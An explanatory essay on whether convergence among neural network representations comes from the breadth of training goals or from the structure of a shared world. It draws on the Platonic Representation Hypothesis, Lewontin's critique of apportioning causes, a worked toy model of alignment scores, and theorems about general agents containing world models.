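# Whether convergence between AI models can be attributed to breadth of goals rather than to the structure of a shared world

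## Representational convergence and its proposed causes

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to represent the same things in similar ways. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers on the way to its output. These numbers result from training rather than being chosen by hand. Researchers often find that the lists from different networks have a good deal in common, and that the similarity is greater among more capable networks. Networks that start from different random settings, differ in size and learn from different material could in principle produce lists with nothing in common.

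The cause of this convergence is disputed. One explanation is that a network with many goals has few ways of representing its inputs that serve all of them. Another is that networks pick up the same structure because they all learn about the same world, whatever goals they are trained for. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because a network with many goals usually learns them all from the same world.

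### Representations and alignment

A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model assigns to an input, an activation being the output of one of the network's units. Comparing two models' vectors number by number makes little sense. The models may have different numbers of units, and nothing ties the third unit of one to the third unit of the other. What one can compare is which inputs each model treats as similar. For each model, take every pair of inputs, measure how similar the two vectors are, and write the results in a table. Alignment is a score for how closely two such tables agree. (It has nothing to do here with whether a model shares human values.)

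This example uses invented numbers for three photographs: a dog on a street, a wolf in a forest and a truck on a street. Model A has two units and represents the dog as (1, 0), the wolf as (0.8, 0.6) and the truck as (−0.6, 0.8). Model B has three units and represents them, in the same order, as (0, 0, 1), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, −0.6). Model C has two units and represents them as (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The similarity between two photographs in a model is the sum of the products of their vectors' matching entries.

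| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| dog, truck | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| wolf, truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have identical tables and perfect alignment, even though they have no vectors in common. A and C assign the dog the same vector, but the photograph most similar to it differs between the two models. C looks like a model trained to identify where a photograph was taken, while A and B look like models trained to tell animals from vehicles. Different goals can therefore produce different tables even when the photographs are the same.

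### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Early work on such similarities dealt almost entirely with computer vision (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) gave the name "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's line about happy families, to the possibility that all networks that perform well represent the world alike. The present debate took shape when *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea across kinds of data. It proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (text, images) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of the joint distribution over the events that generate what the networks observe. The name refers to Plato's cave, with the training data as shadows on the wall and the networks recovering something of what casts them.

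Models could be converging even if the proposed explanation is wrong. Networks might grow alike because their designers copy one another and build for the same hardware, which Huh and colleagues list among the limits of their own case. Their evidence, from 78 vision models and from pairs of vision and language models, shows that competence correlates with agreement between models, but researchers still argue over what kind of agreement this is. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the evidence concerns which inputs are nearest neighbours, which is much weaker than agreement on all distances, and they regard convergence in the stronger sense as open. The case for convergence therefore depends heavily on the argument for why models should converge at all.

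That argument starts from what training does. A training procedure searches a class of functions $F$ for the one that does best on

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[L(f, x)] + R(f),$$

where $L$ is the loss (how badly the model does on input $x$) and $R$ is a penalty on complicated solutions. Huh and colleagues derive one pressure toward convergence from each part of the formula:

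- **Many tasks.** Every training example and every task adds a demand that the representation has to meet, and fewer representations meet more demands.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, a larger class $F$ is more likely to contain it or something near it. Two small models may settle for different substitutes where two large ones both reach the optimum.
- **Simplicity.** A very large model could produce the right outputs through needlessly strange internals. Deep networks, however, lean toward simple fits even without an explicit penalty, and the authors conjecture that bigger networks lean harder.

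Capacity and simplicity affect which good solution a learner finds, but the tasks and the data determine which solutions are good. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" seems to accept this. It grants that special-purpose systems might not converge, because a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share little.

### From many tasks to few representations

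Huh and colleagues call the first pressure the multitask scaling hypothesis. "There are fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for M tasks, they write, when M is smaller than N. The reasoning is about sets. Let $S_t$ be the set of representations good enough for task $t$. A representation good enough for every task lies in all of these sets at once, so

$$S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_N \;\subseteq\; S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_M \qquad (M < N).$$

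Adding a task can strike representations off the list and can never put one on.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why artificial networks built to recognise objects come to resemble the primate visual system. In their example, a network only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Many kinds of network can do that, so there is no reason to expect a given one to resemble a brain. Fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. They define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second, which, as they acknowledge, makes the principle a tautology. They value it for the advice that follows from it, which is to study networks on difficult, realistic tasks rather than simplified ones.

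The inclusion above is a tautology and does not by itself show that representations converge. The two sets are equal whenever every surviving representation could already do the new task. Even a small set may contain representations that are very unlike each other. A network could also be competent at every task by keeping a full copy of the input and leaving all the processing to later layers. Adding tasks will not rule this out unless something forces the network to be economical, so the first pressure must be combined with limited size or the bias toward simplicity.

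Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, concede that the original principle left both difficulty and the size of the solution set undefined, and they prove a version that incorporates economy. They measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer must use for the network to reach a given loss. Suppose the activity of two networks agrees, up to a linear map, at two adjacent layers, and the units in use have a real effect on the next layer. Then the share of the first network's units that match single units of the second, apart from rescaling, is at least the required number divided by the width of the layer. In a layer of 100 units, the guaranteed share rises from 10 per cent for a task that needs 10 units to 90 per cent for one that needs 90. Further theorems extend agreement at the last layer back to the earlier ones. Yamins and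 Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable where tasks are hard enough.

However, both networks in these theorems solve the same hard task. The Platonic hypothesis covers networks whose tasks differ, and for them the set argument is incomplete. It shows that few representations serve each broad set of tasks, but not why the same few should serve both. The obvious possible reason is that both sets of tasks concern the same world.

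### The statistics of a common world

Huh and colleagues do offer an argument of that sort, in a simplified mathematical setting. The world is a sequence of discrete events. A camera or a writer turns each event into an observation, and does so without loss, so that every event has exactly one image and one description and can be recovered from either. The learner is a contrastive one: it receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those drawn at random. If the world is smooth enough, the best such learner arranges its vectors so that the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

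$$\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur near each other. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is positive for things that turn up together more often than chance would have it (a dog and a leash, say) and negative for things that avoid each other. Since observation loses nothing, a dog and a leash have the same value in images as in text. A model of either kind ends up with the same table of similarities.

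Real captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" treats the result as an idealisation. The number of tasks appears nowhere in the derivation, which has one objective and depends otherwise on the statistics of the events. A defender of breadth can answer that the one objective is really many, and the paper itself counts contrastive learning and next-word prediction as training on a great many tasks at once. But then whether a training run is evidence for breadth or for the structure of the world depends on whether it is described as many tasks or as one objective.

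### World, data, goals and learner

Two models can resemble each other because of any of four things they share.

The *world* is the set of entities, their hidden attributes and the rules that generate what a model observes. For example, the positions of cities determine the distances between them. The *data* are the particular observations a model receives. One model may be trained on text about cities and another on satellite images, but both kinds of data come from the same world. *Goals* are the functions of the world that a model is trained to compute, or the outcomes it is trained to bring about. Given the same list of cities, one model might have to estimate distances and another to name the country. The *learner* is everything else, including the architecture, the size, the initial weights and the procedure that adjusts them.

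Formal treatments tend to merge the first two causes, the world and the data. Shi and colleagues describe a model's learning conditions in terms of its data distribution, sample size, model class, objective and training procedure, so the world enters only through the data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a study of small models trained on geometric questions about real cities, separates the world from the process that generates the data. This separation matters for attribution because two models can share no training examples and still have learned about the same map.

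Some of the similarity between models has mundane causes. Two language models may have read many of the same web pages, including their accidental features and boilerplate. Architecture also contributes before any training. Yamins and Nayebi note that untrained networks with random weights often predict brain activity well above chance, though less well than trained ones. Similarity scores can also mislead. Shi and colleagues show that when a researcher compares many pairs of layers and keeps the best result, the score expected from chance alone rises with the effective dimension of the representations, which is roughly the number of independent directions of variation in their tables of similarities.

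*Residual convergence* is the alignment that remains after accounting for shared training data, shared architecture and artefacts of the measure. Only this part of the similarity is worth dividing between goals and world. The correction can never be perfect. Models learn about the world through data, so strictly correcting for shared data also removes some of the world's contribution. And if all deep networks are biased towards simple solutions, changing the architecture won't remove that bias.

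### Two causes in one account

Huh and colleagues attribute representational convergence to both the breadth of tasks models are trained on and the shared world they represent. They argue that models trained on more data and for more tasks need representations that capture more about the underlying reality, and so draw closer to it and to one another. They add that a statistical model of reality would be useful for many tasks, or at least for any task grounded in reality. *Disentangling Representations through Multitask Learning* links the two formally, with a proof that any optimal multi-task classifier learns an abstract representation of the ground truth.

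This may well be right as a description of how large models develop, but it does not settle what would happen if either the breadth of goals or the structure of a shared world were missing. Suppose two models train on different questions about the same cities, and both come to arrange the cities as on a map. Perhaps each had to answer so many questions that only a map would work. Or perhaps, because the cities lie on a plane, two or three questions of almost any kind would have led to the same arrangement. The maps alone do not show which explanation is correct.

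Whether convergence comes mainly from the structure of the world or from breadth of goals matters for models unlike today's. *An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes the hope behind claims of convergence and related ideas, such as John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. The hope is that reality has natural categories that any capable predictor must find, so an AI system's concepts need not be alien and people can interpret the system using concepts they already share. The essay calls this intuition seductive. If the structure of the world is the main cause, a system with narrow or peculiar goals should still form familiar concepts, provided that it learns about the same world, while one trained in an environment with other regularities may not, however many goals it has. If breadth is the main cause, the narrow system is the one more likely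 to form unfamiliar concepts, and a method for reading concepts that succeeds on today's general-purpose models could fail on a specialist trained on the same data.

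## How the number of goals and the structure of the world combine

The claim that models converge because of the breadth of their goals, rather than because of the structure of a shared world, can mean at least three things:

- (a) In a given world, models with more goals are more aligned.
- (b) More goals raise alignment, but only if the world has structure for them to find.
- (c) More goals raise alignment even if the world has no structure.

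A world has structure when regularities among the hidden attributes of its entities help with many different goals. For example, if the entities are cities on a plane, a model that has learned to estimate distances between them can more easily learn to estimate angles. In a world without structure, the answers to each goal are random, so learning one goal doesn't help with another.

The best evidence is for (a). *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* compared models that were trained on the locations of 5,075 cities and had no task in common. When each model had two tasks instead of one, their average CKA (centred kernel alignment, an alignment score from 0 to 1) rose to about 0.85 in the later layers. But the cities were the same throughout, so we would expect this rise under both (b) and (c). Choosing between them requires changing the world as well as the goals.

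The words "rather than" fit (c) best. If (b) is correct, goals and structure produce convergence only together, so it is unclear what it would mean to credit goals rather than structure.

### Why the credit has no unique split

It may not be possible to divide the alignment between models into a percentage due to goals and a percentage due to the world. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) explained why this kind of division fails for genes and environment. He separates two problems that people tend to confuse: finding out which of two mutually exclusive causes produced something, and dividing up a result that several causes produced together. If two men each lay bricks, one can count the bricks to find how much of the wall each built. But if the first man only prepares mortar and the second does all the laying, nobody can work out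 how much of the wall is due to each by weighing the mortar against the bricks.

Neither goals nor the world produces any alignment between models on its own, because a model without goals learns nothing and a goal is a function of the world.

Biologists commonly respond by dividing up the variation in a trait across a population instead of the trait itself. Analysis of variance writes each individual's deviation from the population average as a sum: the average effect of its genes, the average effect of its environment, an interaction term and a remainder. Lewontin objects that the result holds only for the population and environments studied. Genetic variance can be small because genes hardly affect the trait, or because everyone in the population happens to have the same genes, and the analysis gives the same result in both cases. Similarly, if a researcher trained a hundred models with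 different numbers of goals in one world, the world's share of the variation in alignment would be zero because the world never varied, even if a different world would have eliminated the alignment.

This is also why a factor's large share of the variation is a poor guide to what an intervention could change. A trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and still be completely altered by a simple change of environment, which is how doctors can treat inborn errors of metabolism.

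Lewontin makes an exception for additive causes, where changing one has the same effect whatever the state of the other. In that case, analysis of variance does recover their separate contributions. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics because Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges, and the two forces add. Nobody has comparable laws for how goals and the structure of the world each contribute to convergence between AI models.

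Some replies to Lewontin defend a more modest comparison. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that it makes no sense to credit one individual's trait to genes or to environment, but holds that one of them may still be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He thinks analysis of variance is a bad way to measure this and proposes an alternative in another paper. For neural networks, the modest question would be whether alignment changes more when one varies the goals or the world. That question has an answer only once one specifies the range of goals and the range of worlds to compare.

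Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. A difference in yield between crop varieties doesn't show which genes are responsible. Similarly, a "task effect" on alignment is a difference in alignment scores, which could come from the number of tasks, their difficulty, their kind or the amount of data that came with them.

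Lewontin would replace the percentages with what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a table of the trait for every combination of genes and environment. The equivalent here would list the alignment for every combination of goals and world.

### A toy model

For a sufficiently simple model one can work out such a table. The following is an original illustration, not a published result.

A world contains $N$ entities, and a goal is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each entity. Two models each learn $K$ goals, with none in common. Each goal is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and $N \times N$ covariance matrix $C$. The entry $C_{ij}$ is large when goals tend to assign similar numbers to entities $i$ and $j$.

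Suppose each model represents an entity by its answers to the $K$ goals. The similarity of two entities is then the sum, over goals, of the products of their answers. If the first model's goals are $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and the second's are $b_1, \dots, b_K$, the two similarity tables are

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k a_k^\top, \qquad T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k b_k^\top.$$

Their alignment is the sum of the products of matching entries, scaled so that identical tables score 1:

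$$A = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(ST)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(S^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(T^2)}},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. This is CKA without its centring step, which subtracts averages from the tables first.

The average of a ratio is awkward, so the calculation below takes the ratio of the averages.

*The numerator.* Each table is on average $KC$, and the two are independent. The average of $\operatorname{tr}(ST)$ is therefore $K^2 \operatorname{tr}(C^2)$.

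*The denominator.* Multiplying out gives $\operatorname{tr}(S^2) = \sum_{k,l} (a_k \cdot a_l)^2$. There are $K(K-1)$ terms in which $k$ and $l$ are different goals, and each averages $\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$. In the other $K$ terms a goal is multiplied by itself. For a normal distribution those average $(\operatorname{tr} C)^2 + 2\operatorname{tr}(C^2)$. The total is

$$K(K+1)\operatorname{tr}(C^2) + K(\operatorname{tr} C)^2,$$

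and $\operatorname{tr}(T^2)$ has the same average.

*The ratio.* Dividing both by $K \operatorname{tr}(C^2)$ leaves

$$A \approx \frac{K}{K + 1 + r}, \qquad r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}.$$

The number $r$ is the effective dimension of $C$. If goals vary equally along $m$ independent directions, $r = m$. For example, if cities are spread equally in both directions on a plane and each goal is a random mixture of a city's two coordinates, then $r = 2$, however many cities there are. In a world without structure, no two entities' answers are related, so $C$ is zero except on its diagonal, and $r = N$.

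| World | Goals per model ($K$) | $K/(K+1+r)$ | Average of $A$ itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, $r = 2$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Planar, $r = 2$ | 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Planar, $r = 2$ | 10 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Structureless, $r = N = 100$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Structureless, $r = N = 100$ | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Structureless, $r = N = 100$ | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

As the last column shows, the shortcut halves the score for two single-goal models in a planar world but barely changes it in the structureless one. In both columns, alignment rises with the number of goals and falls with the effective dimension.

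The formula reaches one half when $K = r + 1$. This takes three goals in the planar world and 101 in the structureless world, so how many goals count as "many" depends on the world. Within a given world, the number of goals determines how far two models have converged. They converge on $C$, because each table, divided by $K$, gets closer to $C$ as goals are added. In the planar world, $C$ is a map in which two cities are similar if they lie in the same direction from the centre.

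The models also converge in the structureless world, so (c) is true of the toy model. But the final table there has equal numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means each entity is similar only to itself. Both models have learned to tell all the entities apart, which they could also have done by memorising a list of names. Convergence of this kind would not support the hope that AI systems share our categories.

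A real network has produced a table of roughly this kind. *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs* (2022) compared networks that predicted numerical values for images of handwritten digits. The network with one task only had to recognise the digits with large values (7, 8 and 9), and its table barely distinguished the digits. The network with ten tasks had a table with a very strong diagonal, although it was not trained to classify digits. The comparison concerns what a single network represents, so it does not show that two networks with different tasks would agree.

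In the toy model, (b) is close enough to the truth when there are few goals. With 5,075 entities, no structure and three goals per model, the expected alignment is about 0.0006. Without structure, convergence appears only when there are about as many goals as entities.

The toy model also shows that the percentage of a rise in alignment attributed to goals can depend on the order in which the changes are made. The formula gives 0.01 for one goal in the structureless world of 100 entities and 0.77 for ten goals in the planar world. If the number of goals changes first, alignment rises to 0.09 before the world changes, so the extra goals account for about 11 per cent of the total increase. If the world changes first, alignment rises to 0.25 before the goals are added, so they account for 68 per cent.

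One can get rid of this dependence on order. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\frac{A}{1-A} = \frac{K}{1+r}.$$

On a logarithmic scale the effects of the two causes add, which is Lewontin's exception, so the goals get about 40 per cent of the credit whichever cause is changed first. However, nothing about alignment requires that scale, and the split still depends on the end points. If the comparison ends with a hundred goals instead of ten, the goals' share rises to 57 per cent.

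### The goal family as a third cause

$C$, which has so far stood for the structure of the world, also depends on the *goal family*, the class from which goals are drawn. Suppose entity $i$ has hidden attributes $z_i$ and a goal is a function $f$ of those attributes. Then $C_{ij}$ is the average of $f(z_i) f(z_j)$ over all functions in the goal family.

For a hundred towns on a map, $r$ is 2 if goals are mixtures of the two coordinates. If goals are instead functions that fluctuate wildly over a few metres, even neighbouring towns get unrelated answers and $r$ is close to 100. The map is the same in both cases, but it is effectively structureless for a learner with the second kind of goal.

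Two models can also draw their goals from different families. Let the covariances be $C_A$ and $C_B$. As the number of goals grows, the alignment approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_A C_B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C_A^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(C_B^2)}},$$

and this is below 1 unless $C_A$ and $C_B$ are proportional. Suppose that towns have a latitude, a longitude and a population, all uncorrelated and on comparable scales. One model's goals are mixtures of latitude and longitude, the other's are mixtures of longitude and population. The limit is 0.5. With ten goals each the formula gives 0.38, and no number of further goals will take these models past one half, even though they learn about the same towns.

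All seven tasks in the experiment with cities are geometric functions of position, so the experiment varied the number of goals within one family and never changed the family. Even the number of goals is hard to count. The distance task takes two cities, so it contains a separate function of a city for each of the 5,074 others. If each of those functions is a goal, then even the single-task models had thousands of goals, and low alignment between a distance model and an angle model would come from a difference between $C_A$ and $C_B$ rather than from a shortage of goals. Adding tasks would then raise alignment by giving each model a more representative mixture of geometric functions. This would still be an effect of breadth, but not the accumulation of constraints that Huh and colleagues describe. The number of goals is a crude measure of breadth anyway, because ten near-copies of a goal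 have little more separating power (the power to force a model to tell states of the world apart) than one.

### What published theory supports

Theories of networks with many tasks also imply, as the toy model does, that the effect of the number of goals depends on the dimension of the world. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) consider a system that receives noisy observations of a point in a space of $D$ dimensions. For each of several boundaries, the system must report the probability that the point lies on one side. That probability reveals how far the system's best estimate of the point is from the boundary. Distances from $D$ boundaries facing in independent directions are enough to recover the estimate, just as distances to a few known walls can determine a position. An optimal system with at least $D$ such tasks must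 therefore encode the estimate, and with the usual output functions a linear readout can extract it, at least approximately. The noise is essential because without it the system would answer with certainty, and a certain "yes" carries no information about distance.

Linear codes do not guarantee that two models align, because one might stretch the map from north to south and the other from east to west. Vafidis and colleagues show that when random boundaries greatly outnumber dimensions, the directions that encode the separate attributes become orthogonal. The toy model's tables stabilise for a similar reason, because the distortions average out over many random goals. The theorem covers boundaries that are straight in the space of hidden attributes, with an extension to gently curved ones. Here too, then, the goals come from one family, and a family weighted towards one direction would tend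 to produce a stretched map.

*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives a similar threshold for networks that predict numbers. The tasks determine the representation up to a linear transformation only if there are at least as many independent tasks as hidden dimensions. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) found experimentally that learning several tasks gives feedforward networks the kind of representations that support generalisation to new tasks, under both supervised and reinforcement learning.

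The toy model is weaker on the similarity table, which it assumes to be the sum $S$. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2024) derives the table for a simplified network, in which the vectors in the last hidden layer can take any values and training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large vectors and large output weights. When the penalty is small, the solution implies a table close to $S^{1/2}$, the table that gives $S$ when multiplied by itself. Taking the square root makes the directions on which many goals depend less dominant. Using $S^{1/2}$ instead of $S$ changes the expected alignment but not the direction of the effect of $K$. In a structureless world with 100 entities and nearly as many goals per model, expected alignment rises from about 0.50 to about 0.72.

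Without any penalty, the goals hardly constrain the table. Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that almost any output weights will then work, and that the vectors may contain arbitrary extra components that don't affect the output. They also trained networks on six datasets, including robot control, driving and guessing ages from faces. The predicted geometry appeared with a little weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights) but not without it. This agrees with the earlier point that more tasks narrow the possibilities only for a learner under some pressure to be economical.

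A rival theory derives convergence from the training procedure and does not require breadth of goals. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, write that their mechanism has "nothing to do with multitasking". They explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Two networks learn the same outputs from the same examples, but one receives transformed inputs, which stand in for a second modality. Each network has infinitely many best solutions, because one can insert a matrix after one layer and undo it in the next, and almost none of these solutions are aligned with one another. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of data, acts as if it also penalised large gradients. This penalty selects solutions in which every layer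 of one network is perfectly aligned with every layer of the other, even if the networks differ in width and depth.

This is a good argument against treating breadth as necessary for convergence. It does not explain convergence between models with different goals, since the two networks in the theorem compute the same outputs. In the toy model, too, two models with identical goals have an alignment of 1 whatever $K$ is. The theorem adds a reason why a given set of goals should lead to one table. (If the noise in the training labels is equal and independent across outputs, the solution that Ziyin and Chuang describe has the same square-root form as the one above.) They also show that perfect alignment breaks down if each network's *outputs* are transformed differently, even when the transformation loses no information. They say nobody has yet confirmed this prediction experimentally. If it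 is correct, two models that learn about the same world, with goals that carry the same information, can still end up with different tables.

The toy model also ignores inputs, whereas the representations in real networks inherit similarities from them, since two photographs may look alike whatever the goals are. In a deep linear network trained with weight decay and without random batches, Ziyin and Chuang find that the input transformation $Z$ enters the representation at layer $i$ of $D$ as $Z^{(D-i)/D}$. The form of the input therefore matters most in the early layers and less towards the output, so the toy model is most plausible in late layers.

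It also assumes that training changes the representation. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) contrasts networks that learn a shared representation with Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method in which the table of similarities is fixed in advance, so tasks cannot influence one another. If a very wide network barely changes its hidden layers during training, its table depends mostly on its architecture and initial weights, and extra goals will do little to align it with another model.

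A network may also encode its input separately for each task. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) distinguishes such networks from those in which all tasks share one encoding. Training on one task at a time generally produces a shared encoding, which makes learning faster. When the encodings are separate, each can preserve details of the input that its task doesn't require, so the combined table no longer depends only on the goals.

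Finally, the toy model assumes that an AI model succeeds at its goals. One of the seven tasks in the experiment with cities was to decide whether two line segments cross. No model learned this task when trained on it alone, but models did learn it when it was paired with any other task, possibly because the other task supplied usable coordinates. The formula has no term for the way adding one goal can make another learnable.

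## Measuring the breadth of a set of goals

A single goal can require more of a model than a thousand others combined, so separating power is a better measure of breadth than the number of goals. It also has an exact definition.

Suppose that each goal $g$ in a set $G$ has a correct answer $g(w)$ for each state $w$ that the world could be in. A state here settles everything about the world, such as the position of every point on a map. Two states are equivalent for $G$ if every goal has the same answer in both:

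$$w \sim_G w' \iff g(w) = g(w') \text{ for every } g \in G.$$

A model can merge two equivalent states, meaning that its internal activity is the same in both, without causing errors. If it merges two states that aren't equivalent, it will give the same answers in both even though the correct answers differ, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. The separating power of $G$ is the division of the possible states into groups of equivalent states. One set of goals has more separating power than another if it separates every pair of states that the other does and some others as well.

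### Distances, angles and area

A small example world has three points on a plane, A(0,0), B(3,0) and C(0,4). A state of this world is a layout of the points, which takes six coordinates to describe. The table compares three goals that a model might have.

| Goal | Correct answer | Changes to the layout that don't affect the answer | Numbers fixed, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the distances AB, AC and BC | 3, 4, 5 | Shifting, rotating or reflecting it | 3 |
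| Give the angles at A, B and C | 90°, 53.1°, 36.9° | The same, and changing its scale | 2 |
| Give the area | 6 | Shifting, rotating or reflecting it, and many changes of shape | 1 |

The three distances determine the triangle except for its position, rotation and reflection. The angles alone don't distinguish it from a triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10. The area rules out even less. Moving C to (4,4) leaves the area at 6 but changes AC from 4 to about 5.7 and BC from 5 to about 4.1.

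To meet the single goal of giving the distances, a model must keep nearly all the information about the layout. But a model can meet a thousand goals about the area, such as saying whether the area exceeds 1 or 2 and what its square is, while treating any two triangles of equal area as the same.

Counting goals more finely, so that giving three distances counts as three goals, does not help. Giving three angles would then also count as three goals, but three angles fix only two numbers, because the angles of a triangle always add up to 180°.

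Separating power ranks some pairs of goals but not others. The distances determine both the angles and the area, so they have more separating power than either. Angles and area can't be ranked against each other, because changing the scale affects only the area, and moving C to (4,4) affects only the angles.

### Disjoint goals that demand the same distinctions

Two models can have no goal in common and still have to make exactly the same distinctions. Suppose that one model must give the distances and another must give the angles and the area. The angles show that the sides are in the ratio 3:4:5. Triangles with sides $3t$, $4t$ and $5t$ have an area of $6t^2$, so an area of 6 means that $t = 1$. The second model's answers therefore determine the first model's, and the reverse is also true. (This assumes that the three points don't lie on one line.)

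In general, two disjoint sets of goals require the same distinctions exactly when the answers to each set determine the answers to the other.

Whether two goals require a model to make the same distinctions can depend on the world. Suppose that in some world A and B are always 3 apart. Then the angles alone determine all the distances, so a model trained on angles has to make the same distinctions as one trained on distances. If the distance between A and B can vary, it does not have to. Separating power therefore depends on both the goals and the possible states. If a distance model and an angle model converge, the reason may be that a regularity in the world lets angles determine distances, a possibility one might also consider for the models in the experiment with cities.

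Equal separating power does not guarantee that two models end up alike, since each may also retain differences that none of its goals require.

### A theorem about general agents

Real models make mistakes, so an exact division into groups is too strict for them. It is more useful to know how far apart two possible worlds can be before a model has to treat them differently. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) answer this for agents, which are systems that act on an environment to bring about outcomes. They wanted to know whether an agent could become generally capable without learning how its environment works.

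The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. Its policy is a deterministic rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The unknown is now the table of transition probabilities, $P$, whereas in the triangle example it was the layout of the points.

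The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A composite goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. Two sequences satisfy this goal, and each has three sub-goals. The *depth* $n$ of a composite goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, so here it is 3.

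The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ if, for every composite goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. For example, if the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, the agent has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent, with $n$ greater than 1, determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, and that the error satisfies

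$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof relies on either-or goals that work like bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with probability $P$, and the agent has to press it ten times. The agent first steps left to bet that the door will open at most $k$ times, or right to bet that it will open more than $k$ times, and it succeeds if the bet is correct. After each press it has unlimited time to get back to the button, so a sensible agent's chances depend only on the door. If the agent is good at such goals, its first step shows which outcome is more likely.

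Suppose $P$ is 0.3. The chance of at most two openings is then 0.38, and the chance of at most three is 0.65. A perfect agent steps right when $k$ is 2 and left when $k$ is 3. An observer who has never seen the door can find this switch at 3 by asking about each $k$ in turn, and dividing 3 by 10 gives the right probability. An imperfect agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

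Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the opening bet adds one more. A depth of 51 therefore allows 25 attempts, and a depth of 201 allows 100. The formula gives these bounds:

| $P$ | $\delta$ | $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 201 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 201 | 0.01 |

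Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. An agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate at depth 201 must encode $P$ as accurately as the bound requires of a perfect agent at depth 51. This accuracy does not extend to rare events. In the last row, the possible error is as large as the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible without exceeding that error.

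The row with $\delta = 0.75$ assumes that the agent does not randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its first step can achieve at least half the best chance of success on every bet of this kind, even if it knows nothing about the door. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, but only for $\delta$ below one half and with a looser bound.

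### Few deep goals and many shallow ones

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues gives an extreme example of a large set of goals that requires little of an agent. It concerns *myopic* goals, which the agent must achieve with its next step. Any set of next states can be such a goal, so a world with 20 states has over a million of them. Even if an agent is perfect at every one, its policy does not narrow down the value of any single transition probability. For example, in a world where all actions have the same effects, every policy is perfect for myopic goals, whatever the probabilities are.

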